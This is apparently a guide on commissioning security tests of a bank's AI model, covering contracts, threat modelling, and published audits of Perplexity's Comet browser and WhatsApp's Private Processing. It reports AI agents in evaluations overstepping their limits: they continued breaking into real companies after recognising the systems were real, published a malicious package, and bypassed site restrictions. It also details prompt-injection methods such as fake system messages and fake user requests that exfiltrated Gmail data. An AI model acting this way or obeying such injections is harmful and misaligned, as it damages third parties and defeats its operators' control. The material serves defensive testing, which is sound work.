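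Jailbreaks and prompt injection are harder to classify, because the testers send them through the bank's own account but some of the safeguards they try to defeat belong to the provider. In the versions in force in 2025, OpenAI's terms of use barred customers from bypassing its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy barred jailbreaking and prompt injection intended to produce harmful output, unless Anthropic had authorised it beforehand. Trying to get an undeserved refund from the assistant arguably falls outside Anthropic's wording, but trying to get bomb-making instructions plainly needs permission. To the provider, both look like hostile traffic from a customer. If it suspends the account, the bank's live assistant stops working too, so the bank should get written permission and give the testers a separate account.

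Cloud hosts have been more permissive. Microsoft stopped requiring advance approval for tests of customers' own Azure resources in 2017, and Amazon did the same for a list of its cloud services in 2019. Neither lets customers attack the shared infrastructure underneath, and both exclude floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline. The exclusion of floods affects AI tests in particular, because an attempt to run up the client's computing bill can look like one. Providers revise these rules, so the scope document should cite the version in force when the test begins.

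A tester who goes beyond the client's authority has patchy legal protection. In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre proposed a safe harbour in which AI developers would promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith. That October the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting such research from the law on bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought the obstacles to research came from the platforms' control over access. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing a tester or closing their account.

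In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending safe harbours, but only for auditors who follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable for harm. Their glossary describes a different protection for the company under audit, which could receive a lower penalty or immunity if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. That might help a bank that commissions a test, but not its testers. A hired firm therefore still depends mainly on its contract, which should specify who pays if the client authorised testing of something it didn't own.

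### Harm to outsiders

A contract between a client and a testing firm cannot give consent on behalf of third parties, and AI agents can reach third parties' systems quickly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models did this while working in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing partner. Anthropic was evaluating its models' capabilities with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. A firm that uses an AI agent to attack the bank's systems runs the same risk.

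Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one challenge, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target and found the real company instead. In four runs, it broke into the company's systems and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In each of those runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued.

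In another challenge, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. It stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that Claude had never heard of, and Claude used the credentials it collected there to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

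The earliest of these incidents dated from April 2026, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 stored runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. The two affected organisations that it had managed to reach had not detected the intrusions either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident that the review missed, from January, in an evaluation built by the same partner. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It could do this only because it had kept the records, which is a good reason for a client to require complete logs from its testers.

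The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a related problem with a network it had opened on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, a supervised trial of ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the problem. The three July incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A short trial would almost certainly have missed them, so watching a few runs is no substitute for closing the network.

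An agent can cause trouble for outsiders even when nobody has asked it to break into anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder behaviour on real websites, some run by American federal, state and local agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency. It has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

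The bank could cause the same kind of trouble. Suppose its testers plant a web page containing an instruction to send a complaint to a regulator. If the attack works and the assistant has live web access, the regulator receives a false complaint. The testers can get equally good evidence by hosting the web page and a copy of the complaint form on a closed network.

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets them out. They don't bind a customer such as the bank that rents a released model with its safeguards on, but they make a good checklist for any test that involves an agent:

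- **Network.** The test runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only outside connection is to the model's interface. The access keys stay outside it, and the evaluators verify the configuration before every evaluation.
- **Trial escape.** Before the real runs, evaluators have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close human supervision, with orders to stop and report if it finds one.
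- **Solvable tasks.** Evaluators confirm that the model can complete the task, because an agent that cannot reach its target tends to look elsewhere.
- **Scope in the prompt.** The prompt lists the targets, permitted actions and network limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.
- **Stop conditions.** A monitor that has the agreed scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends it.

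The July incidents suggest why most of these rules exist. The statement about internet access was wrong, two of the models went looking online after they failed to reach the intended target, and nobody was monitoring the runs closely enough to stop them. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, although it later described the models' recklessness and motivated reasoning as alignment problems too. The operational part is easier for a buyer to fix. Both organisations thought the network was closed, so the contract should name one person to check that it is.

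A closed network makes a test less realistic because the assistant can't encounter the unpredictable content of the live web. Anthropic's practices allow exceptions when an evaluation of an unreleased model needs the internet. In those cases, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. The bank could apply the same condition and open only the sites that a particular test requires.

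### Secrets and publication

By the end of an engagement, the testing firm holds material that any attacker would want: the assistant's standing instructions, working credentials, transcripts that may contain customers' details, and steps for exploiting flaws the bank hasn't fixed yet. If the testers paste this material into their own AI tools, the suppliers of those tools may hold it too.

A non-disclosure agreement lets the bank claim damages after a leak but does little to prevent one. Brundage and colleagues also recommend practical controls. Testers can work at the client's offices or on monitored devices that the client issues, and a firm can divide the work so that no single person sees everything. They also borrow the "clean team" from company mergers, a group that sees confidential information but takes no part in decisions where that information could create a conflict of interest.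 This would help when one firm tests two competing banks. Some technical methods let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems outside production.

Testers also need to keep some information from the client. According to the paper, test environments should prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests, because a developer who knows the exact prompts can train the model to pass. In a penetration test, the prompts can stay secret only until the report, since the bank needs them to fix its assistant. The firm can still withhold some variations for the retest.

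Publication rights are usually the hardest terms to agree on. Evaluators of advanced models have mostly worked under individually negotiated contracts with strict confidentiality terms, and the public sometimes doesn't learn who they were. OpenAI has published excerpts from its testing agreements, and an association of evaluators has proposed baseline terms.

When a company withholds material, readers can misjudge its safeguards. A review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, illustrates this, although it involved no attacks and so wasn't a penetration test. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which concerns the danger of models acting against their developer's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right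 to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed, although they adjusted some wording after its comments. METR has also worked under other terms. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in the spring, METR saw an unredacted report and described the redactions made for the public version. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact only non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had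 redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

Outside evaluators' access has also widened. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team has, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

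The November terms would suit a penetration test. The bank will often want to show business customers a short summary of a long report, and it has good reasons to leave out working attacks. It could let the testing firm add a sentence on whether the summary omits anything that would change a reader's conclusion. This would not harm the bank if the summary is fair.

Cotra (2026) argues for more disclosure in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that safety standards cannot develop if the public has to rely on evaluators' opaque judgement. Her argument is weaker for penetration tests, because another tester can often repeat the attack and publishing it before the fix would help criminals. Anthropic gave a similar reason for not naming the organisations in its October report, some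 of which had also asked not to be named. Still, the bank could safely publish the number of attempts, the level of access and the criteria for success, and a careful reader would learn a good deal from them.

### Flaws that other products share

Secrecy is most harmful when a finding affects more than the client. A prompt that bypasses the model's restrictions in a bank's assistant may also work on every other product built on that model, and perhaps on models from other developers. If the non-disclosure agreement covers all findings, the bank can change its assistant's instructions while the other products stay vulnerable.

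Reporting such a flaw takes some effort even with permission. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found that the forms run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each accept reports only about the company's own systems, so a tester whose attack works on all three companies' systems has to report it three times. Eight of the 12 reporting systems coordinate with other organisations, nine allow public disclosure and three let the reporter stay anonymous. The forms have between seven and 53 fields. They also differ in what they accept. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack, but its vulnerability programme accepts only three.

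Developers told the researchers that they need the model's version, the product through which the reporter reached it and the location. Most forms ask only for the model's name, but a testing firm with good records can supply the rest. *FLARE-AI*, the form that Longpre and colleagues built in response, can send one standardised report to several developers and coordinators at once. It can also produce a report without storing or sending it, so a firm could prepare the notice while waiting for the client's consent.

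The bank should give that consent in the original contract, before testing produces a finding that someone might want to hide. The clause can require the firm to remove the bank's name and instructions, specify whether the bank or the firm will notify the provider, and set a deadline. The firm would then describe the flaw to the developer of the rented model without mentioning the refund service that the attack exploited.

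## Testing at the idea, development and deployment stages

The bank can bring in a testing firm when its assistant is only a proposal, while programmers are building it, or when it is nearly ready for customers. At the proposal stage, the firm can advise on the design. Shortly before launch, it can attack the whole assistant, but by then the bank may have made choices that it cannot easily reverse.

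### Threat modelling at the idea stage

At the idea stage, the bank might have a diagram and a list of what the assistant should do: answer customers in a chat window, read complaint emails, look up accounts and issue refunds. The firm can write the threat model from these and some interviews. A common first step is to divide the planned system into trust zones, areas in which the owner trusts everything equally. Chat messages and complaint emails come from a zone that anyone can write to. The account records and the refund service belong to a zone that only the bank should control. The rented model runs on its provider's servers, which the bank cannot control or inspect.

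The firm then traces every path that text or commands can take between zones, and asks what an outsider at one end could cause at the other. The complaint mailbox stands out in this design because it connects anyone who can send an email to a program that can pay out money.

In a design review, the firm looks for ways to change the diagram. The part of the assistant that reads emails could lose its access to refunds and pass only an account number and an amount to a separate program. The refund service could enforce the £50 limit itself, or staff could approve every refund that began with an email. The bank has to choose between these options because they differ in cost and in how long customers wait, but at this stage each change only means redrawing a few lines of the diagram.

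The firm hands over the map of zones and paths, a ranked list of possible attacks with the access each one needs, and its recommended changes. It should also supply a list of attacks to try once the assistant exists, so that the testers who arrive months later don't have to repeat the analysis. The bank will still need that later test, because the firm may have missed a path and the programmers may build something that differs from the diagram. If the same firm does the later test, it will partly be testing its own advice.

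### Data, model files and prototypes in development

Once programmers start work, the firm can examine training data, model files, draft instructions, a prototype and tools with provisional permissions. Some serious weaknesses are visible in the code before the product works. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) reports a review of Browser Use, an open-source project that lets a language model operate a web browser. The reviewers read the files that assemble the model's prompt and found no instructions or boundaries to protect the model from hostile text. The code also put the web page's content, which an attacker may control, at the end of the prompt. This was a poor place for it because earlier research suggests that models pay disproportionate attention to the beginning and end of a prompt.

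A review like this shows that an attack is plausible, but the testers have to try it on the prototype to find out whether it works. They can also compare each tool's permissions with what the planned feature needs. Programmers often give a prototype broad access to save time and can easily forget to remove it before launch.

If the bank trains its own fraud detector, the testers can follow the data from its source to the finished model. They might use an ordinary employee's account to change a harmless marked record and see whether anyone notices, or try to swap the model file on its way from the training machine to the live server. Files in some model formats can run code when opened, so the testers also check how the bank's software handles an untrusted file.

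Developers can test a safety filter before the rest of the assistant is ready. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 38,675 pairs of web pages for this purpose. Each pair consists of the same page with and without a prompt injection. A deployed browser agent had encountered most of the injections on live websites. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of the clean pages. At that rate, a filter on the bank's complaint mailbox would hold back roughly 140 of every 1,000 harmless emails. A small detector trained on the pairs wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.4% of clean pages, depending on the format.

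However, Chen and colleagues found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, yet followed the same injection while carrying out a task. A good result for the filter or the model alone is therefore weak evidence of how the finished assistant will perform.

At this stage the firm gives the programmers findings tied to particular files and settings, a list of permissions to remove, and tests they can rerun. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) describes a tool that automates such tests. It uses a language model to generate hostile pages and tries them on an AI assistant inside a live browser. Test results go out of date quickly because the prototype may change every week.

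### The Comet audit before launch

Shortly before launch, testers can attack the whole system and show what an outside attacker would gain. One of the few such tests described publicly in detail was of Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Its sidebar assistant can read the current page and the browsing history, and operate the browser much as a person would, including on sites where the user is logged in.

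*Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes an audit that the security firm Trail of Bits carried out for Perplexity in April 2025. The audit began with a threat model that divided Comet into two trust zones: the user's machine, with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions. The testers then looked at the assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history, because these tools moved data between the zones. An attacker who could influence the assistant might use them to take private data from a logged-in account.

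The testers found four techniques for influencing it:

- **Summarisation instructions.** The page told the assistant how to summarise it, and the steps included visiting other pages.
- **Fake security mechanisms.** The page presented a supposed safety check that the assistant had to complete.
- **Fake system instructions.** Text on the page imitated a message from the people who ran the assistant.
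- **Fake user requests.** Text on the page imitated a message from the user.

The testers combined these into five working exploits. In each, when a user asked Comet to summarise a page the attacker controlled, the assistant sent the contents of the user's Gmail account to the attacker's server. In most of them, the assistant followed a link that redirected to Gmail and copied what it found there as though it belonged to the page. Another exploit used two pages, and a fake user request on the first granted permissions that the second relied on.

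One exploit worked only because the testers' message contained accidental spelling mistakes. When they corrected the mistakes, the assistant identified the message as fraudulent. If they had spelled everything correctly at the start, they might have recorded the attack as a failure.

Trail of Bits drew five recommendations from the audit. Companies should model threats to their AI systems from the start, and treat system instructions, user input and outside content as separate levels of trust. They should give an agent only the permissions it needs. They should also regularly test the system against a library of injection attacks, and validate and monitor its inputs as they would any other untrusted input. The advice on trust levels and permissions concerns the product's design, so a company that receives it three months before launch may find it difficult to follow.

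Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead and later a co-author of *BrowseSafe++*, credited the audit with helping the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". In its account, Trail of Bits gives no attack success rates, describes no retest, and refers readers to Perplexity for information about the repairs. The public evidence that the gaps were closed is therefore Perplexity's own statement.

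### Disclosures after launch

Perplexity launched Comet on 9 July 2025 for subscribers paying $200 a month and made it free for everyone on 2 October, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. On 25 July, Brave reported a way to take over a user's Perplexity account. Brave makes a competing browser, and its researchers were comparing Comet with the agent they were building.

Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack in *Agentic Browser Security* in which the attacker hides instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asks the Comet browser's assistant to summarise the page, the assistant looks up the user's email address, requests a one-time password, reads it in the user's Gmail account and posts both the address and the password as a reply to the comment. The user does nothing after asking for the summary.

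Perplexity introduced a fix within two days, but Brave retested it the next day and found it incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be patched, and Brave published its findings a week later. Further testing showed that Comet still wasn't fully protected against this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again. PPC Land quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying the vulnerability "is fixed". Both companies could have been right if Perplexity meant the attack Brave demonstrated and Brave meant others like it.

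In late August, the security company LayerX found that a single malicious link could make Comet send out email and calendar data. Perplexity reportedly saw "no security impact" and marked the reports "not applicable". In October, TIME wrote that the attack had worked "until recently", which suggests that Perplexity had changed something by then. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) described another attack through hidden prompts, and Perplexity raised the attack's severity classification after publication. Also in October, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* showed that text too faint for a person to notice could steer the assistant when a user took a screenshot and asked about it.

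*PerplexedBrowser*, from Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, describes a flaw reported on 22 October 2025. An attacker could send a calendar invitation that led Perplexity's browser assistant to open files on the user's computer and pass on their contents. Perplexity classified the flaw as critical and, on 23 January 2026, added a rule to the browser's code to stop the assistant from opening local files, regardless of the model's output. Zenity found a way around the rule four days later. Perplexity issued another patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed it on 13 February, 114 days after the original report. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes a second bypass that does not appear in that timeline. SiliconANGLE (2026) also reported a Zenity attack that used the assistant to extract credentials from a password manager.

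Perplexity contested some reports. TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"* covers its dispute with the security company SquareX. Perplexity said that SquareX had sent it only a link to a document that it couldn't open. SquareX said that Perplexity had then quietly released an update that disabled the demonstration. A disclosure that the supplier disputes is weaker evidence than one the supplier has reproduced, as Perplexity did with the file flaw.

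### What the audit achieved

In April, before any customer had Perplexity's browser, the testers found five ways to steal a user's email. If Perplexity blocked them, its first users were safer, even though other people soon found more. None of the later disclosures describes an April exploit that still worked.

The attack Brave reported in July does resemble them. It also began with a request for a summary, used text on a web page and ended in the user's Gmail account. Trail of Bits had recommended separating page content from the user's instructions, but according to Chaikin and Sahib, Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing the two. Brave inferred this from outside, since Comet's code is not public. If the inference is right, Perplexity either had not built the separation by July or had built one that didn't work.

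The July flaw has at least three possible explanations. Perplexity may have blocked the five demonstrated attacks without removing their common cause, it may have fixed the cause and then reintroduced it while finishing the product, or the Reddit attack may have used a route that nobody tested in April. Determining which is correct would require the version that the testers attacked, a record of the changes made before launch and the results of any retest. The bank should keep these materials for its own assistant.

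The later flaws differ more from the April exploits. The screenshot attack used another input channel, the calendar attack reached local files, and LayerX put its instructions in a link. All of them relied on the assistant obeying text that didn't come from the user, so they may share a cause even though they are different defects. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes a more recent flaw that doesn't fit this pattern, in which a malicious browser extension could take over AI features in five products. A test using only hostile web pages would not have found it.

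Competing products had similar trouble, which makes it harder to judge the audit by what happened afterwards. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reported that LayerX tricked six AI browsing tools into revealing sensitive data by presenting the task as a game. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers*, LayerX had told the suppliers in October 2025, but only OpenAI fixed the problem completely. Anthropic's patch was only partly effective, and Perplexity closed the report. Priyadarshini (2026), in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*, covered another comparison, in which four of seven browsers were vulnerable. Comet's flaws therefore don't show that its auditors were careless, but its pre-launch audit didn't protect it from attacks that worked on its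 competitors.

Success rates from before and after the repairs would have made the audit easier to judge. Anthropic published such figures in August 2025, when it limited its release of a Claude extension for Chrome to 1,000 subscribers. Across 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the extension's safety measures and 11.2% with them, PPC Land reported. An 11.2% success rate is still worrying for a product that can read email, but publishing it gave users an idea of the remaining risk.

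### When to test again

An AI system may change soon after it is tested. Even if the bank changes nothing, the provider may update the rented model, so the bank should stay on the tested version where the provider allows it and ask for notice of updates where it doesn't. The contract can then list the changes that trigger a retest.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | It obeys attacks that the old model ignored | The full set of injections and jailbreaks, reworked for the new model |
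| New standing instructions | An added sentence weakens an older restriction | Every forbidden outcome that the instructions are supposed to prevent |
| New tool or wider permission | An injection that used to change only the wording of a reply can now move money | Direct requests to the tool, then injections through every channel that reaches the assistant |
| New data source | Outsiders gain another place to plant text | Planted documents and access rights for that source |
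| A fix | It blocks only the reported version of an attack | The original attack, reworded versions and other routes to the same outcome |

Programmers can rerun automated tests after every change, including small edits to the model's instructions. A new tool or data source also calls for human testing and a review of the threat model, because the existing tests predate it and include no attacks on it.

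Retests of fixes need the most care because attackers can adapt. Chen and colleagues measured how much adapting helps by trying injections from their collection on browser agents in a closed test environment. When an attack failed, one program examined why and another rewrote the injection, and this repeated until the attack succeeded or the attempts ran out. Injections that had succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged reached an average success rate of 78.79% across the agents, with a high of 95.41%. A firm that only replays its original attack after a fix could therefore report a nearly perfect defence against an attacker who would usually get through after a few revisions. The spelling mistakes in the Comet audit show the same sensitivity to wording on a small scale.

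Retests should have a fixed goal, such as getting an undeserved refund, and a set number of attempts in which the testers may change the wording, the placement and the route. When Zenity retested Comet's file block this way, the original attack no longer worked, but an address written slightly differently still got through.

Attackers also change their methods even when the product stays the same. Chen and colleagues added categories to an earlier list of attacks, including fake policy updates and fake verification requests, because these appeared so often on live websites. The bank should therefore also schedule tests at regular intervals.

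These later tests should also cover ordinary infrastructure. Markovic (2026), in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, reports that an autonomous AI agent spent two weeks trying to obtain Perplexity's credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running AI models. It failed, but stole secrets from two other companies. The incident did not involve Comet, and a retest of only the assistant's behaviour would not have covered it.

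### The cost of late fixes

Firms that sell early involvement often argue that a flaw costs many times more to fix late in a project than at the start. Software engineers have repeated versions of this claim since the 1970s, with ratios of 100 to 1 or more. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation it found to a 1981 textbook or related works. Of the nine "studies" of the effect listed in one table, only one used real project data, and several were fictitious examples.

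They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged when each defect arose, when they removed it and how much working time that took. A requirements mistake took a median of 13 minutes to resolve during the requirements review and 24 minutes during system testing. A design mistake took 11 minutes in design review and 13 in system testing. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. The only significant increase was for planning mistakes, and it was threefold rather than a hundredfold, from 8 minutes at the requirements review to 24 in the first tests of the code.

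The study has limits that matter for the bank. Its data stop before delivery, so they exclude repairs to products already in use. For those repairs, Menzies and colleagues cite a 1995 report from the telecoms company Nortel, which found that patching software in the field cost exponentially more than fixing it in system testing. All 171 projects used the same disciplined development method, promoted by the employer of two of the authors. Most were small, with a typical team of six or seven people working for about two months. The analysis also ignored severity, so a missing comment counted the same as a flaw that exposes every customer's mailbox. About a quarter of the fixes were changes to documentation.

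Averages can also hide the slowest fixes. The slowest tenth of requirements fixes took at least 42 minutes at the requirements review and at least 126 minutes in system testing. This increase wasn't statistically significant either, but a few mistakes could still take very long to correct late. Menzies and colleagues accept that bad early decisions about a system's basic architecture may be too expensive to change.

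For an AI system, it therefore helps to distinguish defects that programmers can patch from design choices that the rest of the product depends on. If the refund service doesn't enforce its £50 limit, someone can probably add the missing check in an afternoon, before or after launch, although a flaw found after launch may already have cost the bank money. But if the bank has built its complaints process around one assistant that reads strangers' emails and pays refunds, separating the two jobs could mean new software, new staff procedures and slower service for customers used to instant refunds.

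Comet had problems of both kinds. Perplexity could block the assistant from opening local files because most people can use an AI browser without that ability, though the rule took more than one attempt. Blocking Gmail would be much harder, since reading and writing email is part of what Comet offers. Perplexity can add filters, but *Building Browser Agents* (2025) points out that defences based on detecting attacks usually reduce the chance of a successful attack without eliminating it. The paper calls even a small failure rate unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking.

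Chaikin and Sahib suggest changes to the design instead. The browser should keep the user's instructions separate from page content, check the assistant's proposed actions against what the user asked for, require confirmation before sensitive steps such as sending an email, and keep agent browsing apart from ordinary browsing. They also ask whether an assistant needs access to every logged-in account to summarise a Reddit discussion. A threat modeller could have raised that question from a design diagram of Comet, before anyone wrote code that assumed the access was needed.

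The Comet audit does not show how much difference such a question would have made. Trail of Bits recommends threat modelling "from day one", but it modelled Comet about three months before launch, when the assistant already worked well enough for testers to attack it. Perplexity might also have rejected the advice at the start, since an assistant that can use all of someone's accounts is easier to sell than one that keeps asking for permission.

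Hiring a firm at the idea stage is therefore most worthwhile when the planned system would read untrusted text, have access to private data and be able to take actions, as the bank's would. A short review of that combination could spare the bank an expensive redesign. For an assistant that only answers questions from public fee schedules, the bank could reasonably skip the outside review and save the money for a test before launch.

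## What outside testers find that in-house teams miss, and the reverse

The bank's own security staff could attack the assistant themselves. The usual argument for paying a firm is that specialists have skills the bank lacks, don't share the assumptions of the people who built the assistant, and have seen similar flaws at other clients. But in-house testers know the system, can often see more of it, stay after the test ends, and can get flaws fixed.

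Companies rarely publish what their own testers find, so there is little evidence for comparing in-house teams with outside ones. The most useful evidence comes from the public reports of two firms that Meta hired in early 2025 to examine the same AI system at almost the same time.

### Two audits of WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. AI summaries of unread messages put that privacy at risk because the language model runs on Meta's servers. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promises that people can use such features while nobody outside the conversation, including Meta, can read their messages.

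To keep that promise, Meta runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host computer cannot read it. Before a phone sends any messages, it asks for an attestation, a statement signed by the AMD processor that identifies the software running in the virtual machine. The phone checks this software against a public log signed by Cloudflare, an outside company, and refuses to connect if the check fails. A relay run by Fastly, another outside company, hides the user's network address so that Meta cannot steer one person's messages to a machine it has tampered with. The threat model therefore includes Meta's own engineers as attackers.

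*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) presents NCC Group's audit. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents the audit by Trail of Bits, which also audited the Comet browser.

| | NCC Group | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | From late January 2025, with retests in April | 3 to 28 February 2025, with reviews of fixes in April and May |
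| Effort | 115 person-days | 12 engineer-weeks (about 60 person-days), plus five days on fixes |
| Staff | Cryptography, hardware and AI security teams | Six consultants |
| Method | Mainly reading source code, with some live tests | Reading source code, plus live tests with altered host software |
| Prompt injection | In scope | Out of scope |
| Findings | 21: 3 medium, 14 low, 4 informational | 28: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational |
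| Status in August 2025 | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks | 16 resolved, 4 partly resolved, 8 unresolved |

NCC Group spent nearly twice as long and listed fewer findings, but that does not make it the weaker firm. Its days included retests and a review of the model's instructions. The number of findings also depends on how a firm reports them, since it can split one problem into several findings or mention it without numbering it.

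NCC Group found that someone who joined a group chat late, and could not see earlier messages, could post text that manipulated other members' summaries. The summary might include a link whose address contained private details from the earlier conversation, and anyone who clicked it would send those details to the attacker. Meta stopped summaries from displaying clickable links. Trail of Bits had agreed to leave prompt injection out of its scope, so a client with only its report would not have learned of this attack.

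The firms' methods also affected what they found. Trail of Bits' testers modified the host software that ran the protected machine. They gave the machine a description of a fake hardware device and showed that this could write a value of their choice into its memory at start-up without changing the attestation the phone would see. NCC Group, which mostly read code, reported nothing equivalent.

### The findings that both firms reported

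heise online's *Writing Help* added the two lists together and arrived at 49 vulnerabilities, but this counts some of them twice. Suppose two findings count as the same flaw when they concern the same missing protection and one fix would largely deal with both. By that rule, the reports share seven flaws and contain 42 different ones.

| Shared flaw | NCC Group's rating | Trail of Bits' rating |
|---|---|---|
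| Meta could give each user a different encryption key and so tell users apart | Medium | Medium |
| Phones accepted old software images with known weaknesses | Medium | Informational |
| Phones did not check the processor's claimed firmware version against AMD's certificate | Low | High |
| Phones accepted an attestation from any suitable AMD processor, including ones Meta did not own | Low | High |
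| The host could alter a settings file without changing the attestation | Low | High |
| Phones did not check which service or log a software approval belonged to | Low | High |
| The length of an encrypted reply could reveal something about its content | Informational | Low |

Four other pairs of findings are similar but not identical. For example, both firms worried that a thief could use a stolen key for too long. NCC Group objected that certificates stayed valid for a year, while Trail of Bits objected that the attestation lacked a fresh random number for each connection. Shortening the certificates' life would not have added the random number.

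One firm rated four flaws high and the other rated them low, but most of this difference comes from their scales. Trail of Bits rates severity and difficulty separately, whereas NCC Group combines impact and ease of attack into one overall risk rating. For three of the four flaws, NCC Group also rated the impact high. A buyer who compares firms by how many "high" findings they report may therefore be comparing only their rating systems.

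The firms did disagree about the settings file, which the host passes to the protected machine at start-up and which the attestation does not cover. Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group noted that someone could change the network addresses and port numbers in it undetected, and rated the impact low. Hess and colleagues saw that the file could also set LD_PRELOAD, a variable that makes a Linux program load extra code as it starts. An engineer with access to the host could have used it to run a disguised program inside the protected machine and copy users' messages, while phones still received a valid attestation. Meta fixed the problem both firms had reported by accepting only a fixed list of variables with short, harmless values. But if NCC Group had been the only auditor, Meta might reasonably have postponed fixing a "low" finding about port numbers.

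### Estimating what neither firm found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and making a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for software flaws. Seven of Trail of Bits' 28 findings, or a quarter, were also on NCC Group's list. If NCC Group's 21 findings were a quarter of all the flaws, there were about 84.

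The simple calculation tends to give too high a number when the catches are small. A common correction is:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

n1 and n2 are the numbers of findings in the two reports, m is the number they share, and N is the estimated total. With n1 = 21, n2 = 28 and m = 7, the formula gives N = 22 × 29 / 8 − 1, or about 79. The firms reported 42 different flaws between them, which would leave about 37 that neither reported.

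The estimated total depends heavily on m, the number of shared findings. It would have been 57 with ten shared findings and about 105 with five. Even if seven is the right number, chance alone gives the total a rough 95% range of 43 to 114. The two firms found almost everything if the true total is near 43, but missed more than they found if it is near 114.

Other defensible ways of counting also change the estimate:

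| Way of counting | NCC Group | Trail of Bits | Shared | Estimated total | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered findings, matched as above | 21 | 28 | 7 | 79 | 37 |
| The four close pairs count as matches | 21 | 28 | 11 | 52 | 14 |
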